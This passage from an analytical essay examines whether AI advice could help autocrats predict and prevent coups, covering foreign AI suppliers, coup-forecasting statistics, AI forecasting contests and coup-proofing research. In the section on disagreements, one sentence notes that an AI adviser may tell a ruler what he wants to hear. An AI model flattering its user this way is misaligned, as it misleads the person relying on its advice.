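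### Suppliers abroad

The article with Schneier assumes that the praetorians come from the regime's own people. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies can't build the most capable AI and will have to rent it from abroad. Even in the Emirates, whose plans are among the most ambitious, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that OpenAI is helping to build in Abu Dhabi. The country's AI would then run on machines operated by American companies under American law.

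In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could withdraw access to AI models. According to Schneier (*Essays*, 2026), Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June, and three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from it. The company could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the model off for everyone. Schneier wrote during the shutdown. Gunitsky adds that the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and that the controls ended on 30 June.

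The order wasn't aimed at any dictator, which shows that a ruler could lose his AI adviser for two and a half weeks over a dispute that had nothing to do with him. The harm would depend on what he uses the AI for. If it runs half of his government, payments and permits would stop. If he only consults it about his generals, he would go back to asking relatives, and would be in serious trouble only if the shutdown coincided with a crisis. A supplier that kept the service running but could read his questions might be a worse problem, since the questions would reveal which generals he feared.

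Foreign dependence can also protect a ruler. Gunitsky points out that foreign guards are the oldest coup-proofing device. Byzantine emperors had their Varangian Guard, and in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to form a foreign battalion against internal revolts. Foreigners have few ties to local factions and can't easily take the throne. An American AI company has no candidate for command of the presidential guard and would be hard for a general to bribe. A ruler who relies on one trades some danger from his own elite for some danger from Washington, and many rulers might accept that.

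### A private system in the palace

A ruler who trusted neither his engineers nor his suppliers might run a smaller system of his own, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. No foreign government could switch off a copy already on a computer in the palace, and the developer could not read the ruler's questions if that computer had no outside connection. The engineers would also matter less. Gunitsky and Schneier's praetorians are powerful because they manage a constant flow of intercepts, camera feeds and regional reports. A ruler who types in what he knows about three rival generals has no such flow for anyone to tamper with.

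This independence has drawbacks. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. Rulers could keep the copies they had, but those would gradually fall behind what others were using. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn democratic activists that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen are hard to check for bias or hidden constraints, because outsiders can't see how the developers trained them. An autocrat would have the same difficulty checking them.

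The more serious limit is information. A private system has only what the ruler gives it, and he gets most of that from his intelligence chief and from ministers who dislike one another. For better-informed advice, he would have to connect the system to intercepts, bank records and data on troop movements, and then he would need engineers again. A private system therefore avoids most of the new dependence on engineers, but leaves the ruler as dependent as before on his intelligence chief and ministers. Gunitsky and Schneier's argument seems to weaken the case for this modest kind of advice only slightly, but it seriously weakens the idea of a fully automated autocracy.

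It is also hard to argue that AI advice would both change little and weaken the same ruler. If the advice adds almost nothing, tampering with it or cutting it off would do him almost no harm. The exception is a ruler who trusted the AI so much that he gave up his human sources.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about prediction. The vizier models assume that a competent adviser can tell strong plotters from weak ones, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think threats are too rare and well hidden to identify reliably. Even with a good forecast, the ruler needs a way to stop a plot without frightening his other supporters or relying on officers who won't obey. Neither side says much about bargaining, although a ruler who could make a believable deal with a doubtful general might not need to predict what the general would otherwise do.

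People also disagree about whether a ruler would get honest advice from AI. An AI system isn't seeking promotion, but it may tell him what he wants to hear. The political scientist Henry Farrell and two colleagues argue that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies", in an essay quoted in MediaPost's *the decline of western civilization optimized*.

The last disagreement is over who has access to capable AI. Davidson describes a leader who gains a large advantage because he has the best AI and his opponents don't. Gunitsky expects most autocrats to depend on AI that someone else controls and can cut off. If capable models become available to everyone, both accounts are wrong, and the ruler's generals will be asking AI the same questions about him that he asks about them.

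## How well coups can be predicted

Whether AI could warn a ruler about his generals depends first on how predictable coups are. Researchers have tried to forecast coups and similar upheavals since the 1990s, and have checked many of their forecasts against what happened. But nearly all of this work forecasts which countries will have upheavals, which is what a diplomat or an investor wants to know. A ruler wants to know when someone will move against him and who it will be.

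### How a forecast works

Forecasters usually start with a table in which each row is a country-year, such as Mali in 2012. One column records whether there was a coup attempt. The others contain predictors, facts available beforehand such as the previous year's economic growth or the number of earlier coups. A computer program looks for combinations of predictors that have often preceded coups and uses them to estimate the probability of a coup in a new country-year.

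A flexible model can match past data almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns that won't recur. Forecasters therefore train the model on earlier years and test it on later ones.

Cebotari and colleagues at the IMF built a model to predict coups, using 55 predictors and data from 192 countries. In their training data, which run from 1970 to 2019, coups and failed attempts occurred in only 2.6 per cent of country-years. The model uses decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether growth was below 2 per cent. A single tree picks up too many chance patterns, so the program builds a thousand different trees and combines their answers.

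Forecasters often judge such models by their AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with a coup above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The IMF model scored 0.878 for 2020 to 2022. Ten countries had coups or failed attempts in those years, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model placed at highest risk.

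The nine hits are slightly less impressive than they look. The ranking averages the forecasts for all three years, and a recent coup is one of the predictors, so a coup in 2020 raised the same country's forecasts for 2021 and 2022. Still, identifying nearly all the countries that had coups, out of 192, is an achievement.

The model's forecast probabilities are low. Even in the countries ranked most at risk, the forecast averages below about 20 per cent a year, which makes a year without a coup at least four times as likely as a year with one.

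### What the model notices

Slow-changing facts about a country matter most in the IMF ranking. The strongest predictor over the whole period is the share of elderly people in the population, since countries with very young populations have more coups. Poverty and past coups are also strong predictors. The risk falls sharply only after a country has gone about 23 years without a coup.

Recent events matter less, but growth below about 2 to 4 per cent, food inflation above 10 to 15 per cent and worsening conflict all raise the estimated risk, especially in countries that are already poor, unequal or badly governed. The same shocks barely change the forecast where institutions are strong.

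A ruler can't use these findings to decide what to do. He can't make his population older, and Cebotari and colleagues warn that their methods don't identify causes. They also didn't try to predict the immediate triggers of coups, which they consider "quite random and unpredictable". One of their examples is the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard in July 2023, which reportedly set off the coup there. A ruler would want advice on exactly this kind of decision about a single powerful supporter.

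*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by master's students at the London School of Economics, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that rapid political and economic shifts predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. But the strongest single predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable, and a ruler hardly needs a model to know that his army dominates his government.

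### Why a good ranking can produce mostly false alarms

Andreas Beger and Michael Ward have published coup forecasts that look much worse than the IMF's by one measure and only a little worse by another. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) ranked 161 countries and put Burundi first, with a 12 per cent chance of a coup attempt. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* reports that their models, trained on data up to 2006 and tested on 2007 to 2016, had AUCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the model and on whether it was predicting successful coups, failed attempts or both.

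They also scored the models on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of actual coups that it flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed coups across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Beger and Ward's models scored between 0.02 and 0.05.

Both sets of scores can be true because AUC does not depend on how rare coups are. It compares coup years with quiet years one pair at a time, however many quiet years there are. Fewer than 4 per cent of the country-years in Beger and Ward's data had a coup attempt, and the share has fallen over time. For the 2020 edition of the forecasts, Predictive Heuristics reports a test on 2010 to 2019, when attempts occurred in 1.2 per cent of country-years, or 18 of roughly 1,500. The AUC was 0.810 and the precision-recall score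 was 0.047.

With a suitable threshold, a model with an AUC of about 0.81 could plausibly catch two thirds of the attempts while wrongly flagging a fifth of the quiet country-years. It would catch 12 of the 18 attempts, but it would also flag about 296 of the 1,482 quiet country-years. Only 12 of its roughly 308 alarms, or 4 per cent, would be correct.

A precision-recall score of 0.047 is about four times what random guessing would achieve. Guessing would score about 0.012, which is the base rate, or the share of all country-years with a coup attempt. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, argue that this measure suits rare events better than AUC does. Their model, which covers civil wars and mass killings as well as coups, scored 0.108 with a base rate of 2 per cent, about five times chance. It used only the type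 of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last upheaval.

How much false alarms matter depends on who uses the forecast. Sixteen of the 25 countries at the top of the IMF's ranking had no coup in the test period, but an aid agency could still sensibly watch all 25. EIFO, Denmark's export and investment fund, includes the risk of coup attempts in a model of regime collapse, and a fund with business in many countries can use a forecast that is right on average. A ruler can't spread his risk this way. If the forecast for his country is 12 per cent, he is most likely safe this year but can't count on it, and he had reason to be careful even without the forecast.

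The models also leave out a lot, according to Beger and Ward. They lost about 30 per cent of coup attempts since 1960 because other data for the country were missing, and many of the gaps were in newly independent states, where coups are especially likely. They left out statistics on the size and structure of armies, partly because the sources were patchy. They note that infighting within the military is even more relevant but hard to measure at all. They also could not include what happens in private inside the Kremlin or the White House.

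### Three decades of attempts

The American government has paid for forecasts of this kind since the 1990s. The State Failure Task Force began in 1994 at the request of Vice President Al Gore, with academics working as consultants to the CIA. The group, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, tried to predict civil wars, genocides and sudden changes of regime, including coups. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) was the first independent scholarly evaluation of its work.

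In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published the Task Force's best-known model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They reported over 80 per cent accuracy two years ahead with only a few predictors, chiefly the type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. Parus Analytics says the Task Force's "80% accuracy" is an AUC, so it doesn't mean that four out of five alarms were right. The Task Force had collected 2,700 variables by then, but only a small number turned out to be important predictors.

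According to PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, which summarises a later re-examination, the accuracy of Goldstone and colleagues' model dropped significantly after the period on which they had validated it, and the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. The causes of instability seem to change over time, which is a problem for any forecaster, human or machine, that learns from the past.

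CoupCast came closer to what a ruler might want, because it estimated the risk to each national leader every month. Curtis Bell created it at One Earth Future, a non-profit organisation, and in 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime changes. The leader dataset behind it (One Earth Future, 2021) had more than 130,000 monthly observations by 2019. But coups are rare, and *Predicting Regime Change*, an article on the project, puts the number of positive examples at only about 600.

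One Earth Future's CoupCast project predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, but the organisation's executive director came to doubt that the forecasts could affect policy. It handed the project to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. The estimates in One Earth Future's files end in August 2021. Jonathan Powell, one of the two political scientists who compiled the standard list of coups, now directs CoupCast from the University of Kentucky, where contributors were preparing to relaunch it in spring 2025.

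More recent work has brought new methods but no clear breakthrough in predicting coups. Masunda (2025) proposes a warning system for the African Union and illustrates it with Guinea's 2021 coup, but an example chosen after the event can't show how many false warnings the system would have given elsewhere. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* reports an AUC of 0.95 and warnings 6 to 12 months ahead, but for instability in general rather than coups specifically. Even with an AUC that high, most of a model's alarms can be false if the event is rare enough.

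### When a coup will come

In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) separately estimate whether a country is at risk at all and how soon its leader might fall. They base the first estimate mostly on slow-changing facts such as the country's wealth, and the second on faster-changing signs such as protests and conflict within the government.

The monthly forecasts had an AUC of 0.839 over a test period with eight irregular changes of leader and 3,764 country-months without one. When Beger and colleagues combined these into yearly forecasts, the AUC rose to 0.959, but only because the same models no longer had to predict the month of a change.

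At the threshold the study used, the models caught only about a quarter of the irregular changes, but roughly half of the alarms fell within six months of one. That is far more precise than the coup forecasts, so warnings about timing aren't hopeless. However, irregular changes include popular uprisings and rebel victories. Only 35 per cent of those in the study were classic military coups, while 38 per cent followed mass protests, which grow in public and leave much more evidence than a few officers plotting in private.

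The LSE students suggest comparing each country's risk with its own past. Their model gave Haiti a fairly low probability of a coup in 2024, about 0.3, but this was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's historical average. By their account, a coup followed within weeks. The idea is sensible, but one success doesn't show how many false alarms the method would raise. If each country's risk followed a normal curve, it would be that far above its average in about one year out of 17. Among 150 countries, that would mean about nine warnings a year, while the world averaged three coups and failed attempts a year in the 2010s.

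The decisive event in a coup can come late, as it did in Madagascar. In 2025, a crowd of 69 forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2025) gave a final estimate of a 28 per cent chance of a successful coup anywhere in Africa within six months. That October, the army took power in Madagascar. Mostly peaceful protests turned into a coup attempt once troops joined them, and the commander of an elite unit then claimed the presidency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*. Infant mortality and past coups could have been used to identify Madagascar as a risky country years earlier, but not to predict what that unit would do.

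### Who is plotting

Country forecasts can't help a ruler choose between his generals, because they give one risk of a coup for the whole country in a given year. He would need a test of individuals, which would face the same problem of rare events. The number of people involved is small enough to work through the results person by person.

Suppose a ruler has 200 insiders, of whom 2 are plotting. A test catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the loyal. On average it flags 1.8 of the 2 plotters and 9.9 of the 198 loyal insiders. That makes 11.7 people under suspicion, of whom only about 15 per cent are plotting. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time:

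| Assumption changed | Plotters flagged | Loyal insiders flagged | Share of those flagged who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| The test catches every plotter | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the loyal, not 5% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% |
| There are 10 plotters, not 2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 49% |

Making the test better at catching plotters barely helps, because it already catches nearly all of them. Reducing false alarms helps much more. In the last row, the test becomes more trustworthy only because the ruler is in much greater danger.

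Even the original test has some value, because it shortens the list of suspects from 200 to about 12, and someone on the list is 15 times as likely to be plotting as an insider picked at random. A ruler could benefit from looking more closely at those 12. But a ruler who considered missing a plotter nine times as bad as punishing a loyal insider would punish all of them, including about ten who were innocent.

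The example is also optimistic about the test's accuracy. Catching 90 per cent of plotters while flagging 5 per cent of loyal insiders implies an AUC of at least 0.92, which is better than the IMF model achieved with countries. If the test caught only two thirds of the plotters and flagged a fifth of the loyal, like the country model in the earlier calculation, it would flag about 41 insiders, and only 3 per cent of them would be plotting.

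A second test could help greatly. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 77 per cent of the insiders who failed both would be plotters. But independence is hard to get inside a palace. If a jealous colleague denounces a loyal general and the denunciation also ends up in the police file, a test based on that file will repeat the mistake.

The arithmetic also assumes that each insider is already either a plotter or loyal. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) treats coups as a coordination problem, in which people must decide what to do without knowing what the others will do. Its statistical model separates how desirable a coup is, how strong the regime is and how good people's information is, although this separation depends on the model's assumptions. If coups work like this, an officer who is loyal one day may join a coup the next because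 he has learned that his colleagues are joining. The ruler would then have to predict how officers will respond to one another, which is harder than identifying existing plotters.

### Why plots are harder to learn from than coups

Building a test to identify individual plotters would require many examples of people who plotted and people who didn't. Coups provide some of these because they are hard to hide, but a plot that ends earlier may leave no public trace. The Cline Center lists far fewer conspiracies than coups and overt attempts, although plots that end before any overt attempt are probably more common.

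In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) are confident that they have found all the successful coups in countries with more than half a million people. They think their coverage of failed attempts is good, but they call their coverage of plots more questionable. They keep a separate category for alleged plots, which officials announce with less formal proof.

The political scientist John Chin counts slightly more alleged plots than supposedly genuine ones in their list. In *When Are Coups Fake News?* (2020), he describes similar trouble with his own dataset, Colpus. He and his co-authors excluded 27 events from their coup attempts because of credible concerns that someone had staged them, and kept 14 others even though at least one group denied that any attempt had taken place. Leaders invent some of these stories, and exiles and foreign rivals also spread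 rumours of coups to make a regime look weak.

In 1972 President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines faked an assassination attempt on his defence minister and used it as a pretext to declare martial law. A computer model trained on his account would misidentify who threatened him. Honest accusations can be hard to classify too. In October 2000 Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. It is unclear whether anyone would have tried to take power, and Powell and Thyne removed this case and 166 others because they involved no overt challenge.

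The people on record as loyal are no more reliable as examples. Some of them plotted and gave up, or were waiting for a better moment. The plotters who were caught may have been the careless ones, in which case a model trained on them would learn to recognise carelessness. A ruler's success in preventing coups also makes the record harder to interpret. If he moves a commander he suspects to a distant post and no coup follows, he can't tell from his files whether he prevented one or insulted a loyal man.

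A security service has files that academics never see, and some of those files must describe real plots. But the service also gets money and influence for uncovering conspiracies, and a frightened prisoner may confess to one that never existed. A model trained on those files might therefore become very good at predicting whom the service would accuse, rather than who is actually plotting a coup.

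## What AI forecasting would add to a ruler's view of the danger

The record of plots is too poor to train a statistical model, which has to learn from hundreds of past cases. Forecasting programs built on language models don't need such a dataset. *FutureEval spring results* describes some simple ones that the forecasting website Metaculus runs. Each program searches the internet for news about a question and passes it to a language model. The model considers how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no before giving a probability. It does this five times, and the program combines the five probabilities. A ruler could use the same method to ask about a particular general.

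### How good AI forecasters are

People and programs compete several times a year in the Metaculus Cup by giving probabilities for future events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI system won for the first time in September 2026. The best program had come 25th in June 2025 and eighth in September 2025, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

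Winning the Cup is less impressive than it sounds. Ben Wilson, who compares human and AI forecasters at Metaculus, warned in 2025 that the contest had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs, some of whom answered only a few. The Cup also awards points for answering many questions, which favours programs.

Metaculus runs a harder test called FutureEval, which compares the ten best programs with ten professional forecasters who have excellent records. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. If the programs gave probability b to what happened and the professionals gave it p, the programs score 100 × ln(b/p). A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

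*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the programs by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily produce. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. If the professionals gave a 60 per cent chance to something that then happened, a 20-point gap would mean the programs gave it about 49 per cent, and a 0.26-point gap would mean 59.8 per cent.

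The best human forecasters are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual program. The choice of program also matters a great deal, as a team of all 274 programs lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people who are unusually good at prediction. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100, so even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfection.

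The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result and reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it concedes that its sample is small. The evidence for rough parity seems fairly strong on the questions used in these contests.

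### What the contests asked

Most of those questions have little to do with a ruler's problem. In spring 2026 FutureEval asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver, what petrol would cost in America and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares. It also covered elections, geopolitics, sport and the climate. Public documents contain a lot of information on these subjects, and programs can read them very quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how a program from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. People plotting against a ruler don't publish that kind of information about their plans.

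One Metaculus Cup did ask whether Thailand would have a military coup before September 2025, according to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). But the overall scores average results across many subjects, so they don't show how well AI predicts changes of leader.

It would be hard to show this even with a contest entirely about coups. At the rate of the 2010s, a contest with questions on 50 countries for one year each would include 0.6 coup attempts on average, and more than half of such contests would include none. A program that answered "1 per cent" to every question would usually score very well but be of no use to a ruler.

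Many ForecastBench questions also come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. A ruler wouldn't have this hint, because nobody runs a market on whether a defence minister is loyal. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. But there is some evidence that AI can add information of its own. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that did worse than busy markets by itself, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone.

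Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may offer a better test for politics. It presents three AI companies' forecasts of political events alongside those of experts, so readers will be able to compare their accuracy as the results come in.

### A forecast for Iran

RAND, an American think-tank, has a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting that can estimate a regime's chance of survival. RAND used it for The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (May 2026) to assess whether a popular uprising was likely in Iran. The system gave a 20 per cent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, which was higher than many experts would have estimated.

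RAND produced this forecast without classified intelligence and without the human vetting of inputs and outputs that is normal for a government client. Anthony Vassalo, who heads RAND's work on prediction technology, still calls the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted.

A single forecast that a regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling can't be checked against the outcome, because either outcome is compatible with it. Ten similar forecasts wouldn't settle the matter either. About two of the ten regimes should fall if the true chance was 20 per cent each time, and about one if it was 10 per cent, a difference small enough to be easily hidden by luck.

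The forecast is also about the regime's survival, while a ruler cares about his own. If a general replaced the leader and kept everything else, the regime might count as having survived. And as with the country forecasts of coups, no one in Iran could work out from a single national figure which colleague to worry about.

Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, is much less optimistic than Vassalo about models of conflict. He told The Economist that his team finds only three publicly available models useful, and only once fighting is under way. He considers all of them unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict, because the data often miss what triggers a crisis. Rising inequality, for example, may matter less than a change in how people see it.

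One of the three, a model called CAST, correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. But criminal factions were already fighting there, and past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict. A ruler who fears his own generals wants a warning before anything has happened, and Scognamillo thinks the models can't give one. He was talking about armed conflict, not coups, but outsiders probably have even less to observe before a coup.

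### What the ruler knows and outsiders don't

A ruler could give an AI system information that RAND and Metaculus lack. His security service reports on who meets whom, and he knows which ministers hate each other, who is in debt and who took a demotion badly. People who sell forecasts value such information. The Economist describes a Dubai intelligence firm that uses a network of human sources to build forecasting databases, and a New York centre that gets undercover access to extremists' group chats because people express feelings in them that they hide in public.

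The value of a secret report depends on how often similar reports are false alarms. Suppose outsiders put the chance of a coup attempt this year at 12 per cent, and the ruler learns that two brigade commanders have been meeting in private. The chance rises to 41 per cent if such meetings are five times as common in years with a coup attempt as in other years, but only to 21 per cent if they are twice as common.

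Nobody knows which multiple is right, and a language model may well overestimate it, because people write far more about commanders who met in secret before a coup than about those who met in secret only to complain about their pay. The ruler's own files would help to correct this if they also recorded the innocent meetings and his subordinates had reported them honestly.

De Neufville used to think that human forecasters had a larger advantage because of the judgement people acquire by living among other people. He now believes that they often use it only because a full analysis would take too long, while a program can do a week of his research in half an hour. That may be true of forecasting an election, but a ruler has watched the men around him for decades, and much of what he knows about them has never been written down. A program could certainly find patterns in 20 years of security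 reports that he has forgotten or never noticed, but it would probably help him most by making him weigh what he already knows more carefully, for instance by reminding him that most alarming reports come to nothing.

AI forecasting may also help a ruler think through the threats he faces. Harford points out that forecasting exercises are valuable partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together to work through what might happen. An autocrat can hardly invite his generals to discuss which of them is most likely to overthrow him, so questioning a program in private may be the closest he can get to such an exercise.

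### What would happen if he acted

A forecast that the defence minister might rebel isn't enough for the ruler to decide whether to dismiss him. The ruler also needs forecasts of what will happen if he dismisses the minister and if he doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that even these conditional forecasts can mislead, because the condition may be a sign of something else that affects the outcome.

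Imagine 1,000 rulers, of whom 200 are in serious danger and 800 are fairly safe. Those in danger each face a 40 per cent chance of a coup attempt, and the others face a 5 per cent chance. Suppose that dismissing the defence minister has no effect, but that frightened rulers do it more often. Half of those in danger dismiss theirs, compared with a tenth of the rest.

| What the ruler did | Rulers | Coup attempts | Share with an attempt |
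|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the minister | 180 | 44 | 24% |
| Kept him | 820 | 76 | 9% |

Dismissing a minister looks very dangerous, although it has no effect on the risk of a coup attempt. Even if dismissal reduced that risk by a quarter, rulers who dismissed their minister would still face a coup attempt about twice as often as those who didn't. A forecaster could therefore give perfectly accurate conditional probabilities and still lead a ruler to the wrong decision.

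Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a partial solution to Alexander. A forecaster can add further conditions, such as whether the ruler was already in danger, and hold them fixed while changing only the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The method also depends on knowing which conditions matter. In the example, the answer depends on whether the ruler was already in danger, which is what he is trying to find out.

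Checking the answer is harder still. Researchers can compare a forecast of what will happen with what does happen, but a ruler either dismisses his minister or keeps him, so nobody sees the outcome of the other choice. The institute is trying to get round this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like to measure that decision's effect. This should show whether AI systems can tell causes from mere signs at all. It won't show whether they could do so for a real ruler, because the institute can't rerun his decisions in the same way.

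AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around the end of 2025. The experts expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The impressive results from the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would make the forecasts a ruler would have to act on.

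### Simulated leaders

A ruler might instead want to put his question to an imitation of the general. CIA analysts can already talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, which answer in character, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, discussed the tool on the record. He praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had built it, but gave no evidence that its answers were accurate.

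A proper test would record the imitation's choices before the real leader decided, across many decisions. Those choices would have to predict the leader's behavior better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the leader will carry on as before. Without such a test, a convincing imitation may be worse than a plain probability, because people can easily mistake a good likeness for a good prediction.

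Generals would be harder to imitate than presidents. A president leaves a record of speeches, interviews and decisions, while a general in a dictatorship says little in public, and most of that is praise for the ruler. An imitation based on his public statements would be loyal whether or not he was. The ruler could add his own impressions of the man, but then the imitation would partly reflect the ruler's suspicions.

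### Forecasts that change what they predict

The contests test forecasts of events that the forecasters mostly can't influence, but a ruler may act on a forecast. Scognamillo worries that predictions of unrest, justified or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything has happened.

A false alarm about an insider can provoke the rebellion it predicts. Suppose an AI system wrongly gives a loyal general a 30 per cent chance of rebelling, and the ruler takes away his best regiment. The general concludes that he will be arrested next and starts looking for allies. If he then rebels, the forecast looks accurate, and the ruler will trust the next one more. But a correct warning looks like a mistake if the ruler wins the general back before he rebels.

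A leaked warning could make a coup more likely even if the ruler did nothing. Suppose ten commanders would each join a coup if they expected at least four of the others to join. While each believes that the rest are loyal, none of them joins. If they all learn that the palace's forecasting system puts the chance of a coup at 20 per cent, each discovers that the ruler doubts his officers and that the other nine know this. Some may then expect the others to join. The forecast doesn't have to be accurate for this to happen, as long as the commanders believe that others take it seriously.

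A leak might also frighten plotters into giving up, especially if it led them to think the ruler knew their names. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how secure he already looked. Officers who thought he was strong would take the warning as a sign that he was watching them, while those who thought he was weak would take it as a sign of fear.

Some forecasters already limit this kind of harm by publishing less detail. In April 2026 the International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, predicted how many people in Somalia would leave their homes because of drought, floods and fighting, but it made the published map less precise. The Economist links this to the risk of drawing unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. A ruler can't protect himself by asking for less detail, because a warning that someone in the army may be disloyal adds nothing to what he already knows.

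## What is known about preventing coups

A ruler who believes a warning still has to decide how to respond. Political scientists have studied how hundreds of autocrats tried to protect themselves from coups and what happened next. If researchers had found effective measures that rulers overlook, an AI adviser could help just by passing them on.

Nobody can test such measures by experiment, so researchers compare rulers who took a step with rulers who didn't. As in the example of the dismissed defence ministers, a step that frightened rulers take more often can look harmful when it isn't. Other measures may be possible only for rulers who are already safe, and these can look protective even if they do nothing. This selection problem affects almost all the evidence.

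### Rival armed forces

Many rulers keep presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, so that several armed forces can check one another. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But these rulers didn't face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

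There are two plausible explanations for why such attempts fail more often. The first is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters may find it hard to agree on anything in advance. The second is that some soldiers may fight the coup because they expect the new government to disband their unit. De Bruin closely examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and they mostly supported the second explanation. This fits selectorate theory, in which supporters stay loyal because they fear losing their place under the next ruler.

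Whether a new security force makes a ruler safer overall depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the chance of an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power this way is 2 per cent. If a new force cut the success rate to one in three but doubled the chance of an attempt in its first year, his risk would be 2.7 per cent in that year and 1.3 per cent in each later year. He would break even only after two years.

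The kind of force a ruler creates may also matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, coup attempts became more likely in the year after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but there was no statistically significant change after they created presidential guards or militarised police. That doesn't prove that guards are harmless. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created one, and the army and police overthrew him in 1966.

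De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, points out that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there. Her own data cover 110 countries over fifty years and include cases where it failed. But The Strategy Bridge notes that she can't rule out that rulers create new forces when they already have reason to expect a coup, which could also explain the extra coup attempts.

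### Purges

Autocrats already know to dismiss officers they distrust. *Purging Militaries*, an article that introduces a dataset of military purges, counts 1,007 of them in 116 authoritarian countries from 1965 to 2005, or about 25 a year.

Some of these moves backfired. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey the new chief and within 17 hours had arrested both him and Sharif.

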